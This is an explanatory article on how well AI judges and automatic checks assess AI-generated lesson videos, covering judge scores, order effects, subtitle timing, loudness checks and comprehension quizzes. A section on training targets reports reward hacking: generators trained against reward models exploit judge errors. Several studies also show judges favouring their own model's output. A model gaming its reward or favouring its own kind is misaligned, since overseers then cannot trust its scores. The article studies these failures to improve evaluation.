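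| BlackShiba Labs | 4.58 | 5 | 1477 (1362–1577) | 7 |
| Team 67 | 4.66 | 1 | 1475 (1376–1582) | 8 |
| teacher fat orange cat | 4.53 | 8 | 1388 (1296–1476) | 9 |
| Kuro | 4.63 | 2 | 1380 (1269–1499) | 10 |

Spearman's rho between the judge's and the raters' rankings was −0.17. The raters ranked the judge's first choice eighth and its second choice last. The raters' top three then made 48 new lessons for a panel of ten teachers, school principals and professors. Like the raters, the panel ranked tsunumon first, but it reversed the next two. The panel members agreed only moderately with each other (Kendall's W was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1).

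### What a correlation of −0.17 can prove

Ten systems are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Fisher's transformation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.72 to 0.51, so the result is compatible with anything from strong disagreement to moderate agreement.

The way the organisers chose the ten also lowers the correlation. They took the systems with the highest judge scores, which left little variation in those scores for anything to correlate with. If the correlation across all entries is R, and the judge's scores vary u times as much among the chosen systems as among all of them, the expected correlation among the chosen is

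Ru ÷ √(1 − R² + R²u²).

For the top 10 of 77 in a normal distribution, u is about 0.43. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 across the whole field would have an expected correlation of only 0.24 among the ten, and one with 0.8 would have 0.50, which is just inside the interval. The raters' order is also uncertain, because the Elo intervals of the systems ranked second to eighth all overlap, so even a perfect judge would probably not have matched it.

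The judge's ranking of the leading systems as a whole therefore shows no demonstrable agreement with people's preferences, but it doesn't show that the judge had them backwards. The evidence against its choice of winner is firmer, because tsunumon's Elo interval lies above those of both Team 67 and Kuro. The ratings imply that a rater would choose a tsunumon lesson over a Team 67 lesson about 75% of the time.

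### Human-made videos that the judge marked down

The organisers also built three reference systems outside the competition. One generated lessons with a chain of AI models, and another used Google's NotebookLM. The third searched 257 existing videos with Creative Commons licences and returned the one that best matched the request. Raters compared each reference system with three of the competitors, nine times each.

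| Reference system | Judge's average | Wins against tsunumon | Wins against ScaffoldAI | Wins against Phd.ICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved human-made videos | 3.0 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| NotebookLM | 4.3 | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Chain of AI models | 4.2 | 2 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

The judge scored the human-made videos about a point and a half below these competitors, yet raters preferred the human-made videos in 17 of 27 comparisons. With so few comparisons, that result is consistent with an even contest, but such a large difference in scores would suggest that the competitors should win a large majority.

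According to its own records, the judge deducted most of the lost points because videos missed or only partly covered the requested topic, and few because of factual errors. Lin and colleagues therefore interpret the low scores as a measure of how well the search matched the request. Raters may have forgiven omissions in a well-made video, or not noticed them. The judge's strictness could be an advantage when a lesson must cover a fixed syllabus, but the scores were badly misleading for an assessor who wants to know which lesson people would rather learn from.

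All three reference systems averaged lower than all ten shortlisted systems, so selection by this judge's scores would have kept them out of the second round. The raters never saw the other 67 teams' lessons, so the number of good systems among them is unknown.

### Scores that bunch together

Only 0.19 points separated the systems the judge ranked first and tenth, partly because of the scoring method. Each of the four scores started at 4.0, lost points for faults and gained at most one point for doing better than expected, so almost any competent lesson scored between 4 and 5.

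Some rubric items also did little to distinguish the teams. One item concerned whether a lesson consisted mainly of calculation at the expense of concepts. The judge recorded it for 99.7% of the shortlisted teams' videos, almost always as a strength. In written explanations of their choices, raters cited visuals (34% of explanations), coverage (30%) and examples (26%). The judge's rubric included similar criteria, but the judge gave the leading systems nearly identical scores on them.

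This bunching is called score compression, and it can affect both ends of the scale. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reports that three multimodal judges scored poor answers too high and the best answers too low. Gemini did this less than the two open models. Weak correlation alone explains part of the pattern. In the normal model with r = 0.5, a lesson that people rate two standard deviations below average gets a judge score only one standard deviation below average.

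Stretching the scores afterwards, for example by turning every 4.5 into a 3 and every 4.7 into a 5, doesn't help with selection because it leaves the order unchanged and can't separate ties. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges without changing the order of their scores, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the gain from selection stayed practically the same.

In *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026), a study of 16 models judging the physics of videos, the stricter half of the models and the more lenient half had almost the same average correlation with human judgments. Leniency matters more when scores are compared with a pass mark, especially if several judges share the same one.

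*VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the largest test with recent judges, found this. It gave 239 briefs, including 24 classroom lessons and 10 explanations of research papers, to nine AI agents, which made videos with sound by writing code. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judged the full videos. The third judge was a panel of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which received frames, and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, which received the sound.

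People compared pairs of these videos and could mark both as bad. The three panels gave pairs marked bad an average of 3.81 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.83 they gave pairs in which people picked a winner. With a pass mark of 3.5, both videos would have failed in only 4% of the pairs marked bad. The share of tasks on which Claude Opus 5.5 failed no essential requirement also varied widely by panel, at 84%, 93% and 52%.

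### Comparing pairs, and the effect of order

Asking the judge to choose between two lessons avoids most ties. On 7,000 pairs of text answers, Landesberg found that direct comparison cut GPT-5's ties from 60% to 4% and raised its share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%. About 500 of those pairs were easy, which inflates the results for both methods. In a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer once.

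Pairwise comparison also introduces an order effect, in which the verdict depends on which item comes first. Ogata, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *MEDit-Bench*, encountered a large one. They asked professional editors to cut long videos down to between one and three minutes so that they conveyed a message such as "The revenge of the white rabbit". A Gemini model then compared the editors' versions with ones made by Gemini-3-pro. (The paper gives different version names for the judge in different places.)

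The judge chose the human edit 55.6% of the time when it came first, but only 20.2% of the time when it came second. The verdict must therefore have changed in at least 35% of the pairs, although the videos were the same.

Repeated runs would not have revealed the problem, because any two of three runs agreed on 83% to 87% of the pairs when the order was fixed. The judge's majority verdict, again with the human edit first, matched people's choices only 59.9% of the time (kappa 0.18). Agreement rose to 66.1% on pairs where the people were unanimous and the judge's three runs were too.

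A judge is repeatable if it gives the same answer each time, and valid if it measures the intended quality. A judge that always chose the first of two videos would be perfectly repeatable, but with the order shuffled it would match people only half the time. Poor repeatability does limit validity, by the same square-root rule as for human raters. If random errors make two runs correlate at only 0.64, neither can correlate with human ratings at more than 0.8. The Teaching Monster judge, like the one in *MEDit-Bench*, was repeatable, with a typical standard deviation of 0.14 points when it scored the same video three times.

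A repeat run is more informative if it changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the videos or the starting point for frame sampling. The usual remedy for order effects is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results or discard contradictory verdicts. In *MEDit-Bench*, averaging removed the advantage of being shown first, but the judge still preferred the AI edits 62% of the time, while people preferred the human edits 57% of the time. Ogata and colleagues suggest that the judge may favour work by a related model.

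The videos in this study were edited only with cuts, by editors who ignored the sound, so narrated lessons might give different figures. An assessor can check for an order effect by reversing the order within a few dozen pairs and counting how many verdicts change.

### Which decisions the scores can support

Judges can screen out obvious failures. The Teaching Monster judge gave scores near 1 to off-topic and placeholder videos. Diao and colleagues tested screening more directly by planting defects in finished videos without telling Gemini 4 Argon. The model reported each of these defects in all 15 videos tested for it: a black or frozen picture, heavy blur, a box covering the centre, a mirrored image, swapped halves and another video's soundtrack. The related scores fell by 1.5 to 1.9 points.

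The same judge detected a silent stretch in only 7 of 15 videos and never reported sound that ran 0.5 or 1.5 seconds late. Its reports often described the synchronisation of those videos as good. The 1.5-second delay matches the one in fault (c), where the subtitles are late instead of the sound. A low score is therefore a good reason to look at a lesson, but a high score doesn't show that it is free of faults. Given how the human-made videos fared, people should also check some of the lessons the judge rejects.

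Average scores can rank generators that differ clearly. In *VibeVideoBench*, the average of the three panels ranked the nine systems almost exactly as people did, with a rho of 0.98 (approximate 95% interval 0.90 to 1.00). The systems' averages on finished videos spanned 0.66 points, more than three times the range among the Teaching Monster finalists, and nobody had selected the nine systems by judge score.

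Averaging doesn't remove a bias towards one generator. Relative to the other panels, two of the three panels scored their own model's videos 0.16 and 0.20 points higher than the average system's. The top two systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were only 0.05 points apart, so a bias of this size could decide which one ranks first. There was no clear winner between them in the human votes either.

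The judge's choice between two individual lessons remains unreliable when their scores are close. In *VibeVideoBench*, the combined panels agreed with people on 73% of individual pairs. Agreement was 86% when the scores differed by at least 0.5 points, but 63% for the roughly one-third of pairs that differed by less than 0.2. Re-encoding a video without adding a defect raised its score by 0.12 points on average. Assessors could let the judge decide pairs with a large gap and send the rest to people, after checking on their own material how large the gap has to be.

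### Why a training target is a harder test

A developer may also want to train a lesson generator to earn higher scores from the judge. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including output that exploits the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this exploitation reward hacking, and they call the model that supplies the score a reward model.

Selecting from a large pool causes a milder form of the problem. The top-scoring draft of 1,000 averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on the judge's scale. At r = 0.2, its human rating averages only 0.65 standard deviations above the mean, so most of its apparent advantage is error. Human-rated quality still rises in this model because the judge's errors are random. In training, however, a generator can learn to produce drafts that the judge overrates, and the correlation measured before training then no longer applies.

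When an image generator was trained against a reward model in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training score and a separate measure of human preference rose together at first. With longer training, the separate measure stalled or fell. The generator had started adding people nobody had asked for and drifting towards an anime style, both of which the reward model rewarded. For video, *CoRe* (2026) reports that training against a fixed reward model ended in collapse, which the researchers avoided by updating the reward model during training. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) also treats reward hacking as a weakness of video reward models, and tries to reduce the models' excessive focus on a few top-scoring samples.

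*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) found no clear sign that models learned to fool their judges. It trained models to write animation code, using three multimodal judges that voted on 4 to 12 specific questions for each scenario. For the smaller model, people agreed with the judges on 88.2% of outputs before this stage of training and 88.7% after it. If the model had learned to fool the judges, agreement should have fallen. The raw percentages don't correct for chance, but the design is sensible because specific questions are harder to exploit than a general quality score.

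The Teaching Monster teams may have optimised slightly for their judge, because they could use its feedback to refine their systems during the warm-up rounds. If they mainly learned to avoid its deductions, the leading scores would have moved closer together without the lessons necessarily getting better. Lin and colleagues don't test this. Anyone training a lesson generator against a judge can test for it by having people compare lessons from before and after training without knowing which is which. If the judge's scores rise but people don't prefer the later lessons, the generator has learned the judge's errors.

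## Checking the script, subtitles and timing without a model that watches

Software that generates a lesson assembles it from a script, slides or animation code, chart data, a subtitle file and an audio track. Many faults are already present in these files, and a program can find them by comparing words and numbers. A program can also measure some faults, such as late subtitles or quiet sound, directly in the finished video. These checks don't require a model to watch the whole video, although some comparisons need a text-only judge to interpret a sentence.

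Brief faults are no harder to find this way than long ones. An axis label is one line of animation code whether it stays on screen for three seconds or three minutes, so finding a fault in it doesn't depend on sampling the right frame. A sample of 64 frames has only a 40% chance of capturing fault (a).

### Comparing the script with its source

An assessor can break the script into single claims, find the passage in the source document relevant to each one, and have a judge decide whether the passage supports the claim. *Helping Figures Tell their Story!* (Mondal, Baghirov and Boyd-Graber, 2026) does this for narrated explanations of diagrams in research papers. The judge receives a crop of the figure, OCR text from it, the caption and the paragraphs that discuss the figure, then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. A human presenter's narration helps define which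 ideas should appear and in what order, but it doesn't count as evidence for the claims, so a correct explanation isn't marked down on accuracy for differing from it.

To choose a judge, Mondal and colleagues gave five models and a PhD student the same material and instructions. Gemini-2.5-Flash came closest to the student's scores, with a Kendall's tau between 0.66 and 0.76 on the five criteria, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for GPT-4o. These values are far above 0.29, Qwen3-Omni's best result in Omni-Judge. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but judging is easier when the model receives a narrow question and the relevant evidence. The figures may slightly overstate Gemini's accuracy, because the same student's scores were used both to select it and to measure its accuracy.

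A script can pass a check that its individual claims are supported and still leave out the main conclusion. Narrations written from the figure alone scored 0.78 to 0.80 for support in the paper, almost as high as the 0.80 to 0.83 for narrations written from both the figure and the paper. But the figure-only narrations scored just 0.39 to 0.43 for conveying the main conclusion, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 for the paper-informed ones. PhD students who ranked three kinds of narration for 30 figures clearly preferred the paper-informed one, putting it first 74% of the time and the figure-only one first 17% of the time.

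The study therefore scores coverage separately. A concept counts as covered only if the narration names it and correctly explains at least one thing about its role. This rule could catch fault (d) if someone has put "real interest rate" on the list of concepts the lesson must explain. Comparing the script with its source would probably not catch it, because a source written for economists wouldn't explain the idea either.

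### Comparing the script with slides and charts

Fault (a) is easy to find in the animation code, which plots a column called "inflation" but labels the axis "unemployment". A program can list every label beside the name of the column it describes and flag the pairs that differ.

To catch fault (b), the program needs the chart's data and the times at which the chart and the sentence appear. Suppose the plotted values fall from 4.1% to 2.9% while the narrator says that inflation "rises". Searching only for direction words would cause false alarms, since "the interest rate rises, so inflation comes down" is correct and contains both directions. A text-only judge can handle this without interpreting pixels if it receives the sentence with a line such as "inflation, 4.1 to 2.9, seconds 130 to 138". Comparing the sentence and the data with the source then shows whether the narrator or the chart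 is wrong.

Source files can also show whether a lesson highlights the right part of a picture. When a system recorded the coordinates of each highlight, Mondal and colleagues calculated how much the highlight overlapped the region a human presenter had pointed to. For systems that produced only video, they needed a model to compare frames, and the better of the two they tested agreed with a PhD student's scores at a kappa of 0.76.

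Software can detect some layout faults before there is an image to inspect. *Paper2Video* (Zhu, Lin and Shou, 2025) describes a system that turns research papers into narrated slide talks. The system writes the slides in LaTeX, a typesetting language whose software warns when content doesn't fit on the page, and uses these warnings to find slides that need repair. It then renders several versions of each of these slides with different font and figure sizes, and a model picks the best, because models were poor at adjusting the sizes directly.

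### Matching figures to the slides they illustrate

In *VideoAgent*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a looser kind of match on videos about 50 research papers. GPT-4o judged, yes or no, whether the figures and tables on each slide supported the slide's statements. The table also gives two other automatic measures of the same videos. One is a model's score for how accurately the visuals represented the research. The other is the similarity between frames and narration, measured with AltCLIP, a model that places pictures and text on a common scale. LunWenShuo and Pictory are commercial video generators.

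| Videos | Figures support the slide | Visual score, out of 10 | Frame–narration similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper authors' own talks | 88.62% | 4.74 | 0.596 |
| VideoAgent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.24% | 8.03 | 0.635 |
| VideoAgent with GPT-4o | 73.31% | 7.70 | 0.634 |
| LunWenShuo | 48.57% | 3.76 | 0.615 |
| Pictory | Not applicable | 3.26 | 0.643 |

Google's NotebookLM scored 31.99% on the first measure, mostly because it left out many of the papers' figures. The authors' talks scored highest on that measure but far below VideoAgent on the broad visual score. The similarity measure looks the least useful, because Pictory scored higher on it than the authors' talks despite illustrating the papers with realistic scenes that matched none of their figures.

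The yes-or-no question is the most believable of the three, but it tests relevance rather than accuracy. An inflation chart with the wrong axis label is still relevant to a slide about inflation, so fault (a) could pass. Frame–narration similarity is unlikely to help with fault (b), because "inflation rises" and "inflation falls" are both similar in subject to an inflation chart.

### Similarity to a human-made version

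Zhu and colleagues could also use real talks as a reference, because all 101 papers in their collection had talks recorded by their authors. GPT-4.1 compared the slides and subtitles of each generated talk with those of the author's talk and scored the similarity out of 5, where 2 means partial overlap with substantial omissions or rearrangements. Their system's best versions averaged 1.97, and an earlier system called PresentAgent reached 1.47 with the same underlying model.

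Despite this seemingly poor result, ten people who ranked talks on ten of the papers placed the system's second, behind the authors' own. The system's talks also did well on PresentQuiz, a comprehension quiz that a model takes after watching. A talk can explain a paper well in a different order and with different slides, and a close copy of an author's talk would repeat any mistakes in it. The measure suits projects that aim to reproduce an existing lesson, but most assessors have no human-made version to compare with.

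The speech measure in *Paper2Video* has an even narrower use. It converts ten seconds of sound from each talk into numbers that describe the speaker's voice, then compares the two sets of numbers. The paper's system, which imitates the author's voice, scored 0.646, against 0.045 for PresentAgent. The measure compares how the voices sound, so a narrator could misread every figure in the lesson without lowering the score much.

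### Word error rate, and one missing "not"

To check what the narrator actually said, speech-recognition software transcribes the finished soundtrack and a program lines up the transcript with the script. The standard summary is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N,

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the script.

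It is better to read the list of differences than to rely on the error rate, because the rate counts every error equally. If the synthetic voice skips "not" in "higher rates do not lower prices at once", the sentence has the opposite meaning, but the error rate for a 100-word passage is only 1%. Another 100-word passage in which "a" replaces "the" five times has a rate of 5%, though the errors are harmless. Differences in negations, numbers, units and direction words should be checked first. At a 1% error rate, the list for a 1,200-word lesson has only 12 entries.

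The program should convert the script and the transcript to the same format before comparing them. Otherwise, if the script has "2%" and the transcript has "two percent", the program counts one substitution and one insertion, and a lesson on interest rates could produce dozens of these false errors. Some of the remaining differences will be mistakes by the recognition software, and listening to a few seconds of audio at each difference shows which ones. The software may also fill in a word that the narrator skipped, which is harder to notice because the transcript then matches the script. Running a second recognition program and checking the audio wherever either transcript differs from the script reduces this risk.

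The subtitles need the same comparison, but they don't have to match every word. Netflix's rules for English subtitles for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers forbid paraphrase and allow cuts only where reading speed or timing requires them. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, also accepts some paraphrasing when speech is very fast, and it lets subtitlers remove filler words such as "um". Leaving out a "not" is a fault under both sets of rules.

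### Measuring subtitle lag

Alignment software matches a transcript to the audio and gives a start and end time for every word. Zhu and colleagues used one such program, WhisperX, to time the movements of an on-screen cursor. The subtitle file contains a start time for each subtitle, and subtracting the time when the narrator begins the subtitle's first word gives the lag. If the narrator begins the word "inflation" at 62.4 seconds and the subtitle that starts with it appears at 63.9, the lag is 1.5 seconds.

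If the lag is constant throughout the lesson, as in fault (c), the whole subtitle file needs to move by that amount. A lag that grows steadily suggests that the sound and the subtitles run at different speeds. If the final soundtrack runs 0.3% faster than the version used for timing, the subtitles will be about 1.4 seconds late by the end of eight minutes. The median lag would be only about 0.7 seconds, so an assessor should plot the lags as well as taking their median.

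Netflix's *Timed Text Style Guide: Subtitle Timing Guidelines* requires a subtitle to appear within one or two frames of the first sound, or about 0.08 seconds at 24 frames per second. The start may move by up to half a second to coincide with a nearby cut. The 1.5-second lag in fault (c) is 36 frames. Ofcom's best-known limit, an average delay of no more than 4.5 seconds, would easily allow that lag, but it is for live programmes, where someone has to produce the subtitles as people speak. For other programmes, Ofcom expects subtitles to follow the sound as closely as possible.

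This measurement is one of the clearest cases for not using a judge. Diao and colleagues added sound delays of 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, and Gemini 4 Argon never reported either. Subtraction shows both whether there is a delay and how long it is. Alignment software makes small errors, so an assessor who wants to enforce a two-frame limit should first check some of its word times by ear.

### Reading speed

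Reading speed is the number of characters in a subtitle divided by the seconds it stays on screen. Netflix allows at most two lines of 42 characters, or 84 in total. If a subtitle of that length stays up for 3 seconds, the viewer has to read 28 characters per second. Netflix's limit is 20 for adult programmes and 17 for children's, so the subtitle would need at least 4.2 seconds in an adult programme or 4.9 in a children's one.

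Other publishers set different limits. Paramount's *Timed Text Requirements* sets 18 characters per second, and the University of Melbourne's *Video Captioning Style Guide* sets 180 words per minute. The example has 15 words in its 84 characters, so it would run at 300 words per minute and fail all of these limits. But a subtitle at 19 characters per second would pass at Netflix and fail at Paramount, so assessors should choose a limit before they see the results. They should also decide whether spaces count as characters.

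The check has to cover each subtitle separately, because the average can be within all the limits even when some subtitles disappear too soon. A narrator who speaks 150 words a minute, for example, averages about 15 characters per second. When a subtitle fails, the fix depends on how long the narrator takes to say the sentence. If it takes five seconds, the subtitle should stay up longer, but if it takes only three, the script or the voice needs to change.

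A subtitle that meets the Netflix or Paramount limits may still leave a viewer too little time. Both companies wrote their limits mainly for films and series, while people watching a lesson often have to read a subtitle and study a chart at once. An assessor could reasonably set a stricter limit for subtitles that appear over a new chart.

### Loudness, contrast, frozen pictures and sound delay

The European Broadcasting Union's *Loudness normalisation and permitted maximum level of audio signals* (2023) sets a target of −23 LUFS for a programme's average loudness. LUFS are loudness units measured down from the maximum digital level. The highest peak should stay at or below −1 decibel on a similar scale. For lessons on the web, consistent loudness probably matters more than the exact target. The EBU's *Loudness in Streaming* (2023) lets the playback device adjust the level, and the EBU names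 inconsistent loudness as the leading cause of audience complaints.

The loudness measurement leaves out very quiet passages, so a lesson with half a minute of silence could still meet the target. Silence needs a separate check, in which a program flags any stretch where the level stays near zero for more than, say, two seconds. Gemini 4 Argon missed about half of the silent stretches planted to test it.

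For contrast, Ofcom refers subtitlers to the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which define it as (L₁ + 0.05) ÷ (L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ and L₂ are the luminances of the lighter and darker colours on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Level AA, which organisations adopt most often, requires a ratio of at least 4.5 for ordinary text and 3 for large text. White text on a grey with a luminance of 0.2 has a ratio of 1.05 ÷ 0.25 = 4.2, so it passes only as large text. A program can read the colours of chart labels from the code, but for white subtitles over a changing picture, it has to find the lightest area behind the words in the finished video.

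To detect a frozen picture, a program has to compare every frame with the next. GPT-5 couldn't find frozen clips in SLVMEval partly because it received only one frame from each. A still slide is normal in a lesson, so no single limit on how long the picture may stay still works for every video. The picture is frozen by mistake only if it stays still while the animation code schedules a movement, so the check needs the code as well as the video.

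The International Telecommunication Union gives limits for the delay between sound and picture in *Relative Timing of Sound and Vision for Broadcasting* (1998). In tests in Japan, Switzerland and Australia, viewers noticed the mismatch when sound was about 45 milliseconds early or 125 late, and found it unacceptable at about 90 early or 185 late. The shorter of the two delays that Gemini 4 Argon missed was half a second, nearly three times the 185-millisecond limit.

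The recommended set-up for such tests uses a newsreader whose lips are visible, so the limits suit lessons with a visible presenter. For those lessons, a specialised program such as Synchformer can estimate the delay, although in Omni-Judge it agreed only weakly with people, even where it did better than the judge. A lesson made of charts has no lips to match, and viewers may tolerate a longer delay. The useful check for that kind of lesson is to compare when the code moves a marker with when the narrator mentions it.

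### Running the checks on the four faults

The table shows what these checks find in the interest-rate lesson, first with all the source files and then with only the finished video.

| Fault | With the source files | With only the finished video |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Wrong axis label for 3 seconds | Found by comparing the label with the name of the data | Needs a frame from those 3 seconds and a way to tell what the chart shows |
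| (b) "Rises" over a falling line | Found by comparing the sentence with the data | Needs a model that can read the line |
| (c) Subtitles 1.5 seconds late | Measured | Measured, with text recognition if the subtitles are part of the picture |
| (d) Unexplained idea | Missed, unless someone has listed the idea as one to explain | The same |

These results depend on the files containing the information the checks need. For example, if the chart is an imported image, the code contains only the image's file name, so faults (a) and (b) are as hard to find as without the code.

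### Faults that appear in rendering

A correct file can still produce a faulty video. The rendering software may lack a font, push a label off the edge of the frame or attach the wrong soundtrack. The last step of assembly can also introduce a delay that none of the separate files contains, so an assessor should measure subtitle lag, loudness and sound delay in the finished video.

Text on screen also needs checking at this stage. The code specifies when each label appears, so a program can extract one frame per label, run text recognition on it and compare the result with the text in the code. An eight-minute lesson with 40 labels needs 40 frames, compared with 480 if the program sampled one frame per second. If text recognition returns "inflat" where the code has "inflation", the label has probably run off the edge of the screen. Text recognition also relies on a model that processes images,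 but the model only has to read a known phrase in a single frame.

### Videos without source files

For a video from elsewhere, software has to reconstruct the files. The tools in *VideoAgent* sample frames at a fixed interval, group the ones that look alike, keep the last frame of each group and extract its text. They also transcribe the speech and match each sentence to the slide on screen at the time. A language model then corrects likely recognition errors in the slide text and the transcript.

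This method works for summarising what a video covers, but two of its steps could hide the faults an assessor is looking for. A chart with the wrong axis label looks almost the same as the corrected chart that follows it, so the software would probably group the two and keep only the later, correct frame. A language model given the label "unemployment" beside a paragraph about inflation might treat the word as a recognition error and change it. An assessor using similar tools should keep the uncorrected text and run text recognition on every sampled frame that contains a chart.

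### Lessons that pass every check and explain badly

Suppose a synthetic voice reads out a textbook page on interest rates while the same sentences appear on the slides. The source supports every claim, the word error rate is zero, the subtitles arrive on time at 15 characters per second, and the sound is at −23 LUFS, but a fifteen-year-old might still learn nothing from the lesson. Adding "real interest rate" to a list of required concepts would expose one gap, but whoever writes the list has to foresee what will confuse the viewer, and people who know a subject well often can't. To find out whether the lesson teaches anything, someone has to watch it and then answer questions about it.

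## Testing what viewers learn from the video

A viewer can rate the interest-rate lesson five out of five for clarity and still be unable to work out whether a loan has become cheaper. A comprehension quiz, in which viewers answer questions from the video alone, tests what they can do after watching it rather than what they think of it.

If people take the quiz, no model has to perceive the video. A program can mark multiple-choice answers, and a text-only judge can compare written answers with a reference, which is far easier than grading the video itself. A model that takes the quiz has to process the frames and the sound, with all the limits that this brings. It also probably knew the subject beforehand, so it may answer correctly without having learned anything from the video.

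### Running a quiz with people

The person writing the questions should work from the source document, before seeing the lesson. Otherwise the quiz may omit the same things the lesson does. Some questions should test facts, and others should require viewers to apply an idea to a new case. The viewers should have the background needed to follow the lesson, but should not already know what it is meant to teach.

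They should then answer the questions once without the video. *Investigating Correlations of Automatically Extracted Multimodal Features and Lecture Video Quality* (2020) describes a simple version. Participants answered two to four questions about a lecture video, mixed with a similar number about other videos to make it harder to guess what to look out for. They watched the whole video without pausing or taking notes, then answered the same questions again. In *The Reel Deal* (2025), a study of short AI-generated lessons, people could return to the video during a six-question quiz. The researchers recorded the score, the time taken and the number of returns. This set-up measures how easily viewers can find an answer in the video, as well as what they remember.

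Suppose two groups of 20 people take the same ten-question quiz before and after watching different lessons on interest rates. The figures are invented.

| | Before | After | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson A | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 50% |
| Lesson B | 64% | 76% | 12 points | 33% |

The final scores alone would put lesson B first, although its viewers learned less. Normalised gain corrects for what they already knew:

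normalised gain = (after − before) ÷ (100% − before).

For lesson A, this is 30 ÷ 60, or half of what its viewers still had to learn.

Guessing doesn't affect this figure. With four options per question, someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k) ÷ 4 on average. Lesson A's scores of 40% and 70% therefore correspond to knowing 20% and 60% of the answers, and (60 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) is still 50%. Practice can raise the figure, because people may improve just by taking the quiz twice. If a third group watches an unrelated video and goes from 40% to 45%, about 5 of lesson A's 30 points probably come from repetition.

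The main drawback of a quiz is the number of viewers it needs. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 20 points, 20 viewers give an average that is accurate to within about 9 points. Reliably detecting a five-point difference between two lessons would take about 250 viewers for each. Lin and colleagues considered learning gains infeasible to measure across a whole benchmark and used ratings of teaching quality as a proxy. A quiz is more practical for comparing two generators, since the assessor can pool the gains of viewers who each watch a different lesson.

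### PresentQuiz and the four-second video

A model can take the quiz on every video in a batch. In PresentQuiz, which Zhu and colleagues use for talks about research papers, a language model writes four-option questions from the paper, some about details and some about the main ideas. Gemini-2.5-Flash then receives the video and the questions, with instructions to use only the video and to note where it found each answer. The score is the share of correct answers.

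| Videos | Average length | Details | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' own talks | 375 seconds | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues' system | 234 seconds | 84.2% | 95.1% |
| PresentAgent | 430 seconds | 54.8% | 65.4% |
| Veo 3 | 8 seconds | 36.7% | 58.5% |
| Wan2.2 | 4 seconds | 25.1% | 55.1% |

Wan2.2 is a general video generator, and its four-second clips can't explain a research paper. Gemini still answered 55.1% of the understanding questions correctly after watching them, while guessing would get 25%. It must have known many of the answers or worked them out from the wording of the options. PresentQuiz doesn't subtract the score Gemini would get without a video, so more than half of each understanding score in the table could have little to do with the video.

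The system's talks scored higher than the authors' own on both kinds of question, yet people preferred the authors' talks. One likely reason for the mismatch is that language models wrote both the generated talks and the quiz from the text of the same paper, while an author may skip details to spend longer on a difficult idea. Zhu and colleagues fairly describe PresentQuiz as a measure of information coverage, since it tests whether the answers are somewhere in the video for a viewer that reads every slide and never gets tired.

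### TeachQuiz: telling a model to forget

In *Code2Video*, Chen, Lin and Shou (2025) try to address prior knowledge directly. Their system writes code to make short animated lessons on mathematics and science. Each topic has ten four-option questions, with an emphasis on visual reasoning, such as which movement on a plane corresponds to multiplying by the imaginary number i.

Gemini 2.5 Pro takes the quiz twice. Before the first attempt, it is prompted to identify the topic's definitions, formulas, alternative names and standard examples, and to treat them as inaccessible. If an answer depends on any of them, Gemini must reply that it has insufficient evidence. On the second attempt, the same restriction applies, but Gemini also receives the video and must use it to justify its answers. The TeachQuiz score is the second accuracy minus the first. For lessons made with Claude Opus 4.1, accuracy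 rose from 5% to 91%, a score of 86.

The first step, which Chen and colleagues call unlearning, removes no knowledge from the model. A student who didn't know the topic would guess and score about 25%. A score of 5% shows that Gemini followed an instruction to withhold answers. When the video then mentions a familiar formula, Gemini may stop withholding answers and give them from memory.

An unrelated video produced scores of only 2 to 5, so watching just any video doesn't lift the block. This control doesn't rule out answering from memory, because an unrelated video contains nothing for the model to recognise. A better control would be a lesson on the right topic with a false statement planted in it. A model that had learned from the video would repeat the error instead of giving the textbook answer from memory.

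Chen and colleagues also quizzed people, in five groups of six middle-school pupils and two undergraduates. Each group watched one kind of video on 20 topics.

| Videos | Average length | Gemini's score | People's score | Finished the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, from the channel 3Blue1Brown | 16.9 minutes | 97.1 | 78.8 | 36% |
| Code2Video with Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.0 minutes | 86.0 | 80.3 | 64% |
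| Code2Video with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.6 minutes | 72.0 | 65.3 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 writing the code in one step | 0.9 minutes | 40.0 | 56.6 | 15% |
| Veo 3 | 8 seconds | 2.5 | 8.0 | 47% |

Gemini and the people ranked the videos the same way except for the top two. This is encouraging, though the videos differed so much that most sensible measures would have separated them. Gemini's score of 97.1 can't be a gain over a 5% baseline, because that gain could be at most 95, so it probably comes from a different calculation.

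The human viewers' scores depend partly on patience, since only about a third of viewers finished the 17-minute videos. They also depend on prior knowledge. With the best Code2Video lessons, the pupils scored 88.1 and the undergraduates 55.0, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the undergraduates already knowing some of the material.

### Teaching a model something it doesn't know

*SLATE* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) avoids the need for forgetting by using obscure subjects. Its 90 lessons are built from linguistics-olympiad puzzles about languages with almost no presence on the web. Ten AI systems made silent, static slides for each lesson. A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered questions before and after studying the slides.

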